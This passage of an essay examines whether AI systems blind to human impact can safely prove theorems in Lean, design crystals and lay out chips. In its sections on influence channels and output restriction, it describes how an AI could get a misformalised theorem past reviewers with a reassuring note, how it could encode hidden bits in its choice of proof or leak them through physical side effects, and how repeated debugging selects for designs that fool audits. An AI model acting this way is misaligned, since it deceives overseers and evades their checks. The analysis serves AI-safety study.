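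*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend and found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein found that six kernels accepted that too. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also compared 8,322 Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies, which rules out the possibility that someone had quietly altered a definition in the library.

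None of the AI systems involved was blind to people. Claude learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and people directed the work to varying degrees. The proofs therefore show that the task requires a term the kernel accepts, but they don't show what a blind system has achieved.

Systems that learn mostly from formal material have a more modest record. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry's language model from scratch on about 100 million computer-generated theorems and proofs, with no human proofs. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, close to the average gold medallist's score. This is good evidence that a prover doesn't need a model of humans in a narrow field with a simple formal language.

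AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, covers more of mathematics. It practised by attempting problems in Lean and learning from the proofs that Lean accepted. With a newer version of AlphaGeometry, it reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 Olympiad, and the timeline on Lean's website dates the *Nature* paper about it to November 2025. But AlphaProof started from a pretrained language model, and many of its practice problems were machine translations of human-written ones, so it practised without human judgement but started with knowledge that depended on it. Both results are also far below the level of the 2026 proofs, so it is still unknown how far a blind prover could get in research mathematics.

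### When the formal statement is wrong

A misformalisation is a formal statement that differs in meaning from the informal statement it is supposed to express. The kernel cannot detect one because the informal statement is not part of its input. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) draws a "trust boundary" around the kernel, which guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement but not that the statement is the intended one.

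A small example, adapted from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), shows how this can happen:

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, and it compiles in Lean. But ℕ, Lean's type of natural numbers, includes 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, the equation becomes 0 + 0 = 0, which is true, so the statement is false. Any attempt to prove it will therefore fail, and somebody will probably notice the mistake.

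An error in the other direction, which makes the statement too weak, is harder to catch. Suppose the author restricts a, b and c to positive numbers but mistakenly adds the assumption that a + b = c. The statement is now true and very easy to prove, because (a + b)ⁿ is greater than aⁿ + bⁿ when n is at least 2. The kernel would accept a short proof of a theorem named `FermatsLastTheorem` that does not cover the hard cases. A successful proof is therefore good evidence that a statement is not too strong, but it is no evidence that the statement is strong enough.

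Xena reports that the file with Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups draws on over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library, of which around 5,600 contain the crucial definitions. As of November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional groups that belong to no infinite family. Buzzard considered the fact that Axiom's code proved the statement to be the strongest evidence for it. The proof is strong evidence that the list leaves out no sporadic group, since an omission would make the theorem false and the proof would fail. But if a faulty definition let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would be easier to prove and the proof could still succeed.

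The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is much safer. Well over a year before the proof appeared, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) reported adding it to Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Its writers therefore could not have adapted it to suit the proof, and Claude could not have chosen an easier one.

### How often statements are wrong

Even careful experts make mistakes in formal statements. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing the main results of 50 recent papers in Lean by hand. After an in-depth manual review, they asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for errors. The models found mistakes in the formalisations of 11 papers, or 22%. In another seven cases, the published theorem itself was false as stated because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial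 one. Browning and colleagues fixed all of these before publication, and nobody had found another error by the time of their report.

They rated 207 papers by how hard it would be to state the main result in Lean, and 36 of their 50 statements came from the easiest of five levels. Mathlib still lacks the basic definitions for many areas of geometry.

Larger collections have similar problems. Browning and colleagues note that the Formal Conjectures repository, which had 3,604 statements in October 2026, had merged 511 corrections of misformalisations. That is about one correction for every seven statements, though some statements may have needed more than one. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that 16 problems in a widely used test of AI provers were impossible to prove as written, because of slips such as missing brackets. It also found statements that were easier than the original problems.

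Automatic translation was much less reliable when researchers measured it in 2025. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites a project in which 60.7% of machine-written statements that were valid Lean failed a check of their meaning. According to *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025), the developers of the then-best translation model reported 97% accuracy, but a Lean expert who judged its output put the figure at 67%. Models have improved greatly since then, so these rates are probably too pessimistic for current systems. The gap between the two accuracy figures is still a reason not to let an automatic grader decide whether a statement means what its author intended.

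A statement can also be correct but differ from the one readers expect. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For around 38, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture, but a reader who saw the paper and the code together could easily assume it had.

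### Whether blindness makes misformalisation worse

Many of these errors have little to do with people. To avoid the mistake about 0, an AI needs to know Lean's definition of the natural numbers. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on the repository, lists similar traps, such as a form of subtraction that never goes below zero. A blind system could learn all of them from Lean's documentation and code.

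Browning and colleagues found that other errors arise because experts often rely on conventions they do not state. "The Fourier transform" can refer to different mathematical objects, and a "solution" of a differential equation can meet stricter or looser conditions. One of their 50 theorems, about the thresholds at which random structures acquire certain properties, fails if one quantity equals 1, because its logarithm is then 0. The original paper does not exclude that case, but a specialist would assume that the authors meant to. Browning and colleagues corrected such statements to match the authors' presumed intent, and asked when it was unclear.

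Translating informal mathematics into Lean requires inferring what an author meant, which takes some understanding of what mathematicians leave unsaid, so a blind system would do worse at it. None of these studies measured how much worse, but the disadvantage is probably modest because many conventions show up as patterns in the mathematics itself. For example, a theorem that fails only in a trivial case strongly suggests that somebody forgot to exclude that case, and a system could learn to spot such hints without representing anyone's thoughts. The author can also remove most of the disadvantage by writing the formal statement or answering questions about it.

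Blindness could even help when the same AI writes both the statement and the proof. A person has to judge whether the statement is right, possibly by reading thousands of lines of definitions. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, currently takes over 10,000 lines beyond what Mathlib already provides. A blind AI might add an assumption to the statement by accident, but it could not choose to hide it where a tired reviewer is least likely to look.

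### The choice of theorem

A system that can prove theorems still needs a way to choose which ones to prove. Lean would accept a proof that 7,345 + 2 = 7,347 as readily as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A theorem is worth proving when people find it useful, surprising or beautiful, and a blind system has no way to predict that. If it had to choose its own problems, it would need a proxy objective, such as the number of theorems it proves or how often later proofs cite them, and it could produce a great many results that nobody wants.

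People can avoid this by supplying a list of problems, which also lets them leave out dangerous ones, such as finding a fast way to break encryption. But people can choose badly too. In 2026, some enthusiasts called for AI to formalise all known mathematics as quickly as possible. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, are sympathetic to the aim but think a careless effort would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage. The AI systems that made such an effort feasible know plenty about people, so that knowledge doesn't guarantee a good choice of work.

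### Proof and human understanding

Some mathematicians object that a correct proof is only part of what mathematics is for. The mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematical progress should be understood more broadly, as the growth of human understanding. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) apply a similar distinction to the Riemann hypothesis. When the Lean community certified the proof, mathematicians could explain publicly why they accepted the theorem, but explaining why the argument works is a separate task.

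Rubinstein's guide to the proof shows how much of that work remained. Its second version, from 22 November, ran to 265 pages and reduced the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims in classical language, none of which it proved outright. Buzzard raised a similar point about Fermat's Last Theorem. His own project had also promised a document that would let people explore the modern proof, and he doubted that Anthropic would produce one.

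A system blind to human impact would be badly suited to explaining proofs, because a good explanation depends on what the reader already knows and where they are likely to get stuck. The blindness would matter much less for finding a proof.

A valid proof that nobody understands may be less valuable, but it stays valid, and its obscurity alone harms nobody. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) argue that human understanding remains valuable for satisfying curiosity, forming preferences and making collective choices even when AI no longer needs people to catch its mistakes. If they are right, mathematicians have good reason to want proofs they can understand as well as verify, but this does not make a prover that is blind to human impact dangerous.

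The reply has a limit, because somebody still has to understand the statement. Otherwise, people may rely on a theorem that doesn't mean what they think it does. But understanding a statement usually takes far less work than understanding its proof, and mathematicians can leave the proof to a blind system and the explanation to people or to an AI that models its readers. The two jobs do have conflicting requirements. Sernau's shortened proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000.

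## How information about people enters and leaves formal tasks

People who write Lean files choose theorem names, add comments for other readers and pick definitions that suit the mathematics they care about. An AI that reads these files can learn something about the people who wrote them, and an AI that writes such files can influence whoever reads them next. Both routes are hidden human channels, which carry information about people to an AI, or influence from an AI to people, through a formal task. A task that tolerates blindness to human impact can therefore still reduce an AI's blindness.

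### Traces in the task statement

A university can have an AI schedule exams without mentioning students, by asking it to sort 400 numbered items into 20 groups of at most 25 so that no two linked items share a group. The items are exams, the groups are time slots, and a link means that at least one student takes both exams, so the pattern of links shows which subjects students combine. The university can number the exams instead of naming them, but it can't delete the links, because some students would then have two exams at once.

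*Thoughts on Human Models* uses the term "implicit human models" for such traces. Even a generic puzzle contains a little information about its designers, and one they tuned to encode a problem about people contains more. How much an AI can learn from these traces depends on what else it knows. An AI that knew nothing about universities could find clusters in the links but would have no reason to connect them with students, while one that had read about timetabling might recognise the puzzle at once.

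People also choose how a task is worded. Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, tested AI provers on Lean statements that differ in form but not in mathematical content. Reordering a theorem's arguments or changing its notation can take a prover from almost always proving it to almost never proving it. The prover's success therefore depends on its user's writing habits as well as on the mathematics.

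The researchers weakened this effect by having a program rewrite each statement in several equivalent ways and dividing the prover's attempts among the versions. With the same total number of attempts, the prover became less sensitive to wording and proved more theorems, so here narrowing a channel improved performance. A prover can also work one step at a time and be given only the proof state, which is Lean's record of the current assumptions and remaining goals. Several wordings can lead to the same state, so less of the author's phrasing reaches the prover, but such provers are often weaker.

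### Preferences in the arrangement of the world

Someone who finds a house of cards in an empty room knows not to knock it over because, as AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) explains, somebody must have stacked the cards and would not have made the effort without caring about the result. A lack of traces can also be informative. In an example from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a spotless carpet beside a paved path suggests that people have deliberately avoided walking on it.

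Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this kind of inference into an algorithm. In their main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase that stands in the way. The robot did not watch Alice earlier. It sees only the present state of the room, s₀, in which the vase is intact. It then considers many possible sets of preferences, θ, and works out how probable each one makes the state it sees:

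p(s₀ | θ) = the sum of p(past | θ) over every possible past that ends in s₀

The robot adopts the θ that makes this probability highest. The calculation assumes that Alice usually picks actions that serve θ well, choosing each with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the value of the action and its likely consequences.

In a simplified version with made-up numbers, the robot considers it equally likely, before looking, that Alice wants to protect the vase and that she doesn't care about it. If she doesn't care, she has a 50% chance of breaking it each time she crosses the room, and if she does care, she never breaks it. If the vase has survived one trip, the probability that Alice cares is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or about 67%. After five trips, it rises to about 97%.

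Shah and colleagues compared their algorithm with a method that needs no model of Alice and penalises the robot for actions that put some states of the world out of reach, such as breaking something beyond repair. Both methods protected the vase, but they differed when a toy train needed a new battery to keep running and the robot's instructions mentioned only the door. One of the two batteries had already been used and the train was still moving, so Shah and colleagues' robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and gave it the other battery. The robot without a model of Alice treated using a battery as damage and let the train stop. However, it did better when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The intact vase was then no evidence of her preferences, and Shah and colleagues' robot walked straight through it.

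These were tiny simulated worlds, and the researchers told the robot how each one worked and which features might matter. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, extended the idea to simulated robots with realistic physics. Their algorithm could use a single snapshot of a cheetah-like robot balancing on its front leg to infer how it had got there and learn to do the same. But they note that if Bob's room is messy because he has been too busy to clean it, the mess does not show how clean he would like it to be.

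All this inference depends on a human model, namely the assumption that Alice chooses actions for their value. Without such an assumption, a human-blind AI could store every detail of the room, including the intact vase, and learn nothing about what Alice wants. Similarly, Mathlib's contents show which theorems its contributors thought worth the effort, but only to an AI that makes a similar assumption about those contributors. Blindness then depends more on preventing the AI from working out that people left these traces than on removing every trace.

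### Names, comments and training data

Lean's kernel ignores comments, and a proof stays valid if someone consistently renames everything in it. AI provers, however, make heavy use of names. *VERITAS* (2026) describes a prover that searches 176,873 Mathlib declarations by splitting their names into words, so that a goal containing `Nat.choose` leads it to `Nat.choose_symm`. According to *MathAdv* (2026), provers sometimes invent names that sound like they belong in Lean's library but don't exist.

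A prover can fail because people have renamed a theorem. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) analysed failed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover. Unknown names appeared in 19% of the failures, and 93% of those names had once been correct. For example, Mathlib's maintainers had replaced `add_right_neg` with `add_neg_cancel`. An up-to-date list of names would solve this problem without any information about why people prefer them.

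Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, tested five models on 68 exercises from the Natural Number Game, which builds up arithmetic in Lean from basic axioms, and replaced the names with increasingly random strings. All five models took longer. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also proved fewer theorems, while GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 showed no statistically significant loss. Hiding the names seems to slow models that reason at length without making them less accurate, at least on elementary exercises. But all five had already learned from human text, so the random strings removed hints without removing what the models knew about people.

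Removing text from the training data may not be enough either. In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) trained a program to use a molecule's structure alone to guess which of 1,815 authors had published it. The molecules came from ChEMBL, a public database of compounds and their biological effects. The program's first guess was right for 27% of new molecules, and a correct name was among its first five guesses for 60%. Guessing the most common authors would have been right about 0.03% of the time.

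They then trained a second program to predict whether a molecule acts on a given protein. Its inputs were the protein's identity and the first program's guesses about the author, without the molecule's structure. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.652, and a similar program that was given the structure scored 0.656. A system trained on such data could therefore learn which laboratory works on which protein instead of learning chemistry. Neither score is high, and the experiment doesn't prove that other chemistry models take this shortcut. The knowledge of laboratories' habits came from data that contained no words, but it is a very thin human model, with nothing about what chemists believe or find convincing.

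Developers can test for the shortcut by keeping each author's molecules entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Human influence on the concepts themselves is harder to remove. Hadari and Koberda propose letting isolated groups of AI systems develop their own mathematics to see which of our concepts reappear. They think such an experiment probably could not be entirely free of ideas from its designers and training data.

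### Feedback on results and on process

In the 2021 conversation, Shah conceded to Garrabrant that process feedback could greatly increase how much a physics system learns about people. This is because a result can often be right or wrong regardless of anyone's opinion, but there is no agreed standard for good reasoning that a grader could apply mechanically.

Suppose a prover submits a 40-step proof and the only feedback is whether Lean accepts it. The prover receives at most one bit of information, which depends on the mathematics. If a mathematician instead marks each step as sensible or not, the prover receives up to 40 bits, which also depend on the mathematician's training, taste and patience. An excellent but unfamiliar step may get a bad mark. To get good marks, the prover has to form a human model by learning what this particular grader finds sensible.

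Garrabrant considered the possibility that people have access to a core of good reasoning that isn't specific to humans, even though they can't write it down as a program. Graders who relied only on that core would reveal little about themselves, and well-intentioned aliens could replace them without making the system worse at physics. But Garrabrant thought graders would also have to oversee the system, and that their oversight would bring in much of what is specific to humans, even if the task did not.

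Formal proof offers a partial alternative. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes how a prover can take a step, inspect the new proof state and use Lean to check whether it has made progress. This provides process feedback without a human judge. Lean can confirm that a step is valid and show what remains to prove, but it can't determine whether the step was wise. Olejniczak and colleagues give the example of replacing x > 1 with x > 0, which is valid but discards information, so a prover that needs the stronger fact later will get stuck. A good teacher would have warned the prover about this, and without one it has to learn from many more failures.

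### Mutual information as a test

Garrabrant suggested that an overseer might look for something like mutual information between an AI's internal workings and people. For two quantities X and Y, it is

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X, in bits, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains after learning Y. If the AI's contents reveal nothing about people, the mutual information is zero.

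In the discussion afterwards, Donald Hobson objected that this test counts too much as information about people. Suppose that half of all days are cold and that people wear coats on exactly those days. A weather model that records whether each day is cold then shares one bit a day with people's choice of clothing, although it has no model of clothes or people. Hobson wanted to measure the mutual information conditional on physics and other background facts. Given the temperature, the weather model reveals nothing further about coats, so the measure falls to zero. Garrabrant agreed that plain mutual information was not the right criterion and had meant only that a workable test might resemble it.

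Hobson's correction depends on which facts count as background. In the chemistry experiment, the program calculates its guesses about the author entirely from the molecule's structure. If the structure counts as background, the guesses contain no further information about the author, and the measure is zero even for a system that works by recognising chemists. The background should therefore include the laws of chemistry but not a collection of molecules that people chose to make. For many other tasks, it would be hard to decide what belongs in the background.

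Mutual information is also defined only relative to a probability distribution, and humanity has only one history, so somebody would have to decide which alternative histories to include. Garrabrant considered it intractable to calculate and thought that the right concept, perhaps a "logical mutual information", did not exist yet. The number of bits is also a poor measure of danger, because a single bit recording whether reviewers read the appendix is more useful to a deceiver than thousands of bits about a laboratory's favourite molecules.

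A practical substitute, used by Blevins and Quigley, is to train a second program to predict some fact about people from the AI's data or internal workings. If it succeeds, the information is there, but the test can't prove that the information is absent, because the second program may be too weak to find it.

### Explanations, repeated selection and physical effects

An AI influences people most directly by writing to them. For example, a prover might add a note to its proof saying that an odd-looking assumption in the theorem is standard in the field. The note doesn't affect Lean's check, but it may lead a busy reviewer to accept a misformalised theorem. Even a system blind to its effects on people could learn to write such notes if its training rewarded reviewers' approval.

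Developers can also open a channel without noticing, because repeated debugging selects for designs that fool their audit, even if none of the systems has a human model. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation. Suppose only 1% of the systems a team might build would produce a good design, and the audit passes 90% of good designs and 10% of flawed ones. If the team builds one system and gives up when the audit rejects its design, it adopts a good design in 0.9% of projects and a flawed one in 9.9%. If it keeps building systems until a design passes, it adopts a flawed one in 0.099 / (0.099 + 0.009) = 92% of projects.

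This calculation treats every new system as a fresh draw. Real debugging does better than that if the team finds the cause of a flaw, and worse if it only removes the symptoms that its audit can detect. Outer-loop optimisation can still pass on much less information than training on approval. A team that picks one of eight finished systems passes on at most three bits about its own judgement, while a million approval ratings could pass on up to a million bits. The team can protect itself by reserving one group of reviewers to consult only once, after the debugging is finished. But if they reject the design, the team has to abandon it or find new reviewers.

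Repeated selection is much safer when a machine selects by a sound rule. Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak (2026), in *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen*, had an AI rewrite existing Lean proofs to make them shorter and quicker to check. A separate program kept a new version only if it improved a fixed score and every required version of Lean accepted it. The final proofs for 60 problems passed all 127 checks. People chose the score, but no reviewer's opinion of a proof affected which version was kept, and further attempts could not make an invalid proof more likely to pass.

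Computation can also affect people without any official output. Hadari and Koberda describe AI as computation that happens in a physical system, and physical systems use power, give off heat and take time. These effects can vary with the calculation, and people or equipment nearby may detect them. Checking the output does not prevent this. Isolating the computer and releasing answers at fixed times can make the effects harder to detect, but adds some expense and delay.

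### Restricting the output

Restrictions on output are useful mainly as a safeguard in case an AI turns out to know more about people than its developers intended. The tightest useful restriction is to allow only a yes or a no, which carries at most one bit and so can't contain a persuasive argument. The bits add up over many questions, though, and 20 answers are enough to single out one of about a million possibilities. Even one bit can do harm if the question is whether a bridge is safe. The main drawback is that the user has nothing to check. A mathematician who asks whether a conjecture is true would have to trust a "yes" that comes without a proof.

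A formal proof can be checked without trusting the AI that wrote it, but it also gives the AI more room to pass on information. Most theorems have many valid proofs, and an AI that could choose freely among 1,024 of them could convey ten bits through its choice. Lean would accept any of them because it checks only whether a proof is correct. Developers could reduce this freedom by passing each proof through a separate program that rewrites it by fixed rules. Milikic and colleagues used a program like this as their last step, though they did so to make the proofs more efficient.

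A stricter method is to check the proof, delete it and publish only the fact that it passed. People then receive one bit of information, and they don't have to trust the AI to believe it. But they lose the argument, which may be worth more to mathematicians than knowing that the theorem is true. If an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, for example, they would learn that it is true without seeing the proof.

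Developers can keep the proof and discard the commentary. In Li's experiment, each model wrote a plan in English and a proof in Lean as separate items, and only the proof went to the checker. If developers delete such a plan unread, the model can still use it to organise its work but can't use it to persuade anybody. Theorem names need the same treatment, since a name can mislead a reader as easily as a comment can. However, overseers then lose evidence of how the system reached its answer, which they might need if they suspect that it isn't blind to human impact.

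All these methods work best when the answer is short or a program can check whether it is correct. They work less well for chip design, because engineers need the whole layout and no checker can guarantee that it includes everything they care about.

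## Materials and chip layout, and the harms their objectives leave out

Engineers have no test that shows a new material or chip is finished, as Lean does for a proof, so they give an AI a physical proxy objective, such as a crystal's stability or the length of a chip's wires. An AI can score well on these objectives without a model of people, but the objectives may leave out a serious harm. If adding another physical limit to the objective would have prevented that harm, the AI's blindness to people did not cause it.

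### How an AI proposes a new crystal

Batteries and semiconductors depend on inorganic crystals, and chemists have made only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. According to *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials* (2026), the database of crystals synthesised so far has 245,944 entries. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GNoME predicted that about 380,000 candidate crystals would be stable. Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystal structures directly, and researchers can fine-tune it for a wide range of uses, according to *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026).

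MatterGen is a diffusion model. Its developers trained it to remove random noise that they had added to known crystals. To propose a new crystal, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until a repeating arrangement of atoms remains.

Newer systems build physical rules into this process. Atoms in a crystal have oxidation states, roughly their electric charges, that have to cancel out. In lithium oxide, for example, two lithium atoms at +1 balance one oxygen atom at −2. *OxiGen* (John, Jelfs and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can only output balanced combinations. The model produced stable, unique and new crystals at a higher rate than any other method in the paper's tests.

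Users can add their own requirements. *Finetuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation* (2026) describes how to steer a trained model towards a target, such as a certain volume per atom, without retraining it. Software then removes duplicates, compares the candidates with databases of known crystals, predicts their energies and tests whether they are stable.

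A crystal is stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging themselves into other materials. Suppose a candidate contains equal numbers of atoms A and B and has an energy of −0.40 units per atom. Two known materials, A₃B and AB₃, have energies of −0.30 and −0.42 units per atom. An equal mixture of them contains the same atoms as the candidate and averages −0.36, so the candidate is stable against that mixture. If the candidate's energy were −0.33 instead, it would tend to break down into the two known materials.

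The most useful candidates are both new and stable, and they are hard to find. In *Crys-JEPA*, Liu, Kazeev and colleagues (2026) found that generated crystals close to known ones tend to be stable but not very new, and that stability drops quickly with distance from known crystals. Their method screens candidates using a learned measure of energy differences and trains the generator further on the promising ones. Even a stable crystal may be impossible to make in practice, so *Beyond Structure* (2026) proposes that AI should design the manufacturing procedure as well as the structure, and that automated laboratories should test it.

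None of these steps requires knowledge of what people believe or how they act, so blindness to people should hardly affect an AI's ability to find stable crystals. But a stable crystal can be poisonous, and the checks for stability and novelty do not cover toxicity.

### Three products that met their targets

Leaded petrol, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and PFAS show what such an objective can miss. Human chemists developed all three, and the key substances are molecules rather than crystals, so these cases are evidence about the objectives but not about the software.

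In 1921, Thomas Midgley of General Motors discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stops knocking, a fault in which petrol ignites too early in an engine. The additive left lead deposits in the engine, so manufacturers mixed in other chemicals that carried the lead out through the exhaust and into the air.

Between 1976 and 1980, as American refineries cut the lead in petrol, Americans' average blood lead level fell by about 37%. In 2005, Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled seven studies that had followed 1,333 children in total. A rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of 3.9 IQ points, after adjustment for factors such as the mother's IQ. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that leaded petrol had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 per person. That total comes from a model, but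 the evidence that lead harms children's brains is very strong.

Midgley's team also developed CFCs, in 1928, to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or could catch fire. CFCs were neither, so their developers had considered human safety and met the limits they set. But CFCs are so unreactive that they survive for decades in the lower atmosphere and drift up to the stratosphere. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that sunlight there would break them apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone in a cycle:

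Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the cycle unchanged, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. In 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third since the 1960s. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. A 2013 modelling study by Arjan van Dijk and colleagues estimated that the treaty restricting CFCs would prevent about two million skin cancer cases a year by 2030.

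PFAS are a large family of chemicals, many of which resist heat, water and grease because their carbon-fluorine bonds are very strong. Manufacturers used one of them, PFOA, as a processing aid in making the non-stick coating Teflon. An objective that covered only the finished coating would have left PFOA out. This is a good reason to have AI design the procedure along with the material, as *Beyond Structure* proposes, because limits can then apply to everything the factory uses and releases.

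PFOA stays in human blood for years. In 2013, Vaughn Barry and colleagues studied 32,254 people around a Teflon plant in West Virginia, where PFOA had entered the drinking water. For each roughly 2.7-fold increase in estimated lifetime exposure, the rate of testicular cancer rose by 34% and that of kidney cancer by 10%, though the kidney result could have been chance. In 2012, Philippe Grandjean and colleagues reported that children in the Faroe Islands with twice as much of the main PFAS in their blood had about half the antibody response to two routine vaccines. Both studies are observational, so other differences between the people could explain part of the effect.

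### Would more limits have been enough?

Limits on toxicity, persistence and release would have stopped all three products, provided that somebody measured the right quantity:

| Product | A limit that would have excluded it | A limit that it would have passed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Toxicity of the exhaust | Persistence of the additive itself, which breaks down in the engine |
| CFCs | Persistence in the air | Toxicity and flammability |
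| PFOA | Persistence in water and soil | Build-up in fish |

A standard safety test limits how much a chemical can build up in fish. PFOA passes because fish clear it through their gills, while people have no comparable route. Similarly, female rats clear PFOA within hours. To set a good limit, chemists need to know how human kidneys handle the substance.

Limits on the properties of a substance work better than bans on named substances. When manufacturers phased out PFOA, some switched to a related chemical, GenX, which also persists in water and damages the livers of laboratory animals. An AI told only to avoid PFOA could easily make the same choice, because the permitted molecule most similar to PFOA is likely to perform well too.

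The replacements for CFCs show how a limit on one harm can lead to substances that cause another. Hydrofluorocarbons contain no chlorine, so they don't damage the ozone layer in the same way. But HFC-134a, which car makers adopted widely, lasts about 14 years in the air and, over a century, warms the climate more than 1,000 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. A newer refrigerant, HFO-1234yf, lasts only days in the air, but it breaks down into trifluoroacetic acid, which persists in water. A limit on persistence therefore has to cover a substance's breakdown products as well.

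An AI that is blind to people could do much of this work. It could trace where each atom of a product goes until it reaches a harmless form, because that depends on chemistry, air and water. A model like OxiGen could even distinguish forms of the same element, such as chromium with an oxidation state of +6, which causes cancer, and chromium at +3, which is much less dangerous. Toxicity predictions would be least reliable for the newest materials, since the data come from substances already tested. That may be a smaller problem for highly symmetrical crystals, where *Substitution-Based Analysis* found that current generators add little to what researchers can get by swapping elements in known crystals.

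Release is harder to predict because it depends on what people do. They may spray a CFC from a can, seal it in a refrigerator or let it escape when they dump the refrigerator. They may also ignore a ban. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that emissions of one CFC had risen by about 25% since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. A blind AI could not have predicted this increase from chemistry.

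One solution is to assume that everything a factory makes will eventually escape. This removes the need to predict behaviour, but it also rules out materials that are safe only because people handle them well. Suppose each tonne of lead in car batteries brings benefits worth 10 units and does 100 units of harm if it escapes. If recyclers lose 1% of the lead, the net benefit is 10 − 1 = 9 units per tonne. If careless recyclers lose 30%, the result is a net loss of 20 units. A planner that assumes complete release rejects the battery in both cases, so it avoids the loss from careless recycling but gives up the 9 units where recycling works well.

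Blindness accounts for the loss of those 9 units in this example, and the loss disappears if somebody who knows the local recyclers supplies the true figure. The specification also needs a cap on total production, because a blind AI can't predict demand, and a release that is harmless from one workshop may be disastrous from a worldwide industry. With these additions, materials design tolerates blindness quite well. Poisoners are a separate problem, because they want the material to be toxic.

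### What AlphaChip minimises

Chip layout also has a physical objective, but the main harm it omits is of a different kind. A layout program decides where to put macros, which are large blocks such as memory arrays, and standard cells, which are far smaller and contain individual logic gates. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Google system now called AlphaChip, which places macros one at a time and learns from a score at the end.

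Ideally, the score would measure the finished chip's speed, power use and area. But commercial software takes hours, sometimes over a day, to evaluate one design, and the system needs hundreds of thousands of examples to learn from. Mirhoseini and colleagues therefore used a proxy objective that is quick to compute.

*Wirelength* estimates how much wire the layout needs. For each group of components that a wire has to connect, the program draws the smallest rectangle that contains them all and adds its width to its height:

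length = (max x − min x + 1) + (max y − min y + 1)

If the components are at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 6), the estimate is 4 + 6 = 10. The program adds up these estimates for the whole chip, with a correction for groups that have many components. Shorter wires usually mean a faster chip that uses less power.

*Congestion* measures competition for wiring space. The program divides the chip into a grid, plots a simple route for each wire and works out how much of each square's wiring capacity the routes would take. The score is the average over the most crowded 10% of squares.

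*Density* measures how tightly the components fill each square. In the 2020 version it was a fixed limit, and the system could not place a macro where it would exceed the limit. A later open-source version adds density to the score. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tested that version with weights that partly followed advice from Google engineers:

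proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

For one layout of a small processor called Ariane, this comes to 0.102 + 0.5 × 0.518 + 0.5 × 0.973, or about 0.848. The three terms are on adjusted scales, and lower is better.

### The dispute over AlphaChip's results

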